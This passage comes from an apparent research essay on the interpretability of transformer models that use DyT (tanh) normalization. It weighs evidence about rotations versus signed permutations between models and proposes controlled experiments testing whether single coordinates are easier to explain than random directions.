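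and the trace of $P$ is usually close to zero. McCann also finds that the eigenvalues have the distribution expected of random rotations. The eigenvalues of a large random signed permutation are likewise spread almost evenly around the unit circle, so that test probably can't tell the two apart either. The entries of the fitted matrix could. A signed permutation has a single 1 or −1 in each row, while the entries of a random rotation in 512 dimensions typically have a size of about 0.04.

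Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When each direction in which one Pythia model's autoencoder writes a feature is matched to the closest such direction from another model's autoencoder, the cosine similarity averages 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation should have moved these directions too, and the closest of 16,000 random directions in 512 dimensions would normally have a cosine below 0.2 with a given direction. McCann considers the high similarity misleading because the autoencoders don't work on each other's models, but that doesn't explain why the directions match so closely.

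Researchers could train several DyT models from different starting points and align each pair twice, once with the best rotation and once with the best signed permutation. If the signed permutation worked almost as well as the rotation, the models would be putting similar features on single axes. If only the rotation worked, the features would be spread over many coordinates despite the tanh. A successful signed permutation would show that different training runs arrive at the same coordinates, but not that people can understand them.

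### A direct test of readability

None of the DyT studies described so far tests whether single coordinates are easier to interpret than random directions. Fillingham and colleagues come closest in subject, but they study features found by sparse autoencoders.

A direct test would compare coordinates with random directions inside each model. For each direction, a person or a language model would read the passages with the highest and lowest values, write a short explanation, and use it to predict the values on new passages. The score would be the correlation between predicted and actual values. The person or language model shouldn't know which directions are coordinates, and the random directions should vary about as much as the coordinates do, since a direction that hardly varies is hard to explain.

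The comparison also needs a matching RMSNorm model. Adam may make coordinates somewhat special in both designs, so the experiment should measure how much larger the advantage of coordinates over random directions is in the DyT model. Training each design once with Adam and once with OrthoAdam would separate the effect of tanh from that of the optimizer. All four models should reach a similar loss, because otherwise a difference in readability could reflect how well they learned.

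Researchers would have to test random directions both before and after the tanh. Tanh is an increasing function, so ranking the passages by a single coordinate gives the same order before and after it. A random direction mixes many coordinates, so applying tanh to them first can change which passages score highest. Testing random directions only before or only after the tanh could make single coordinates look more or less meaningful by comparison.

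Finally, the explanations should predict both when a coordinate is active and what it does. If a coordinate seems to indicate French text, setting it to its average value should mostly affect predictions about French, and more selectively than the same change along a random direction. Without this check, a coordinate could look readable because it correlates with French, even if the model uses many other coordinates to represent French.
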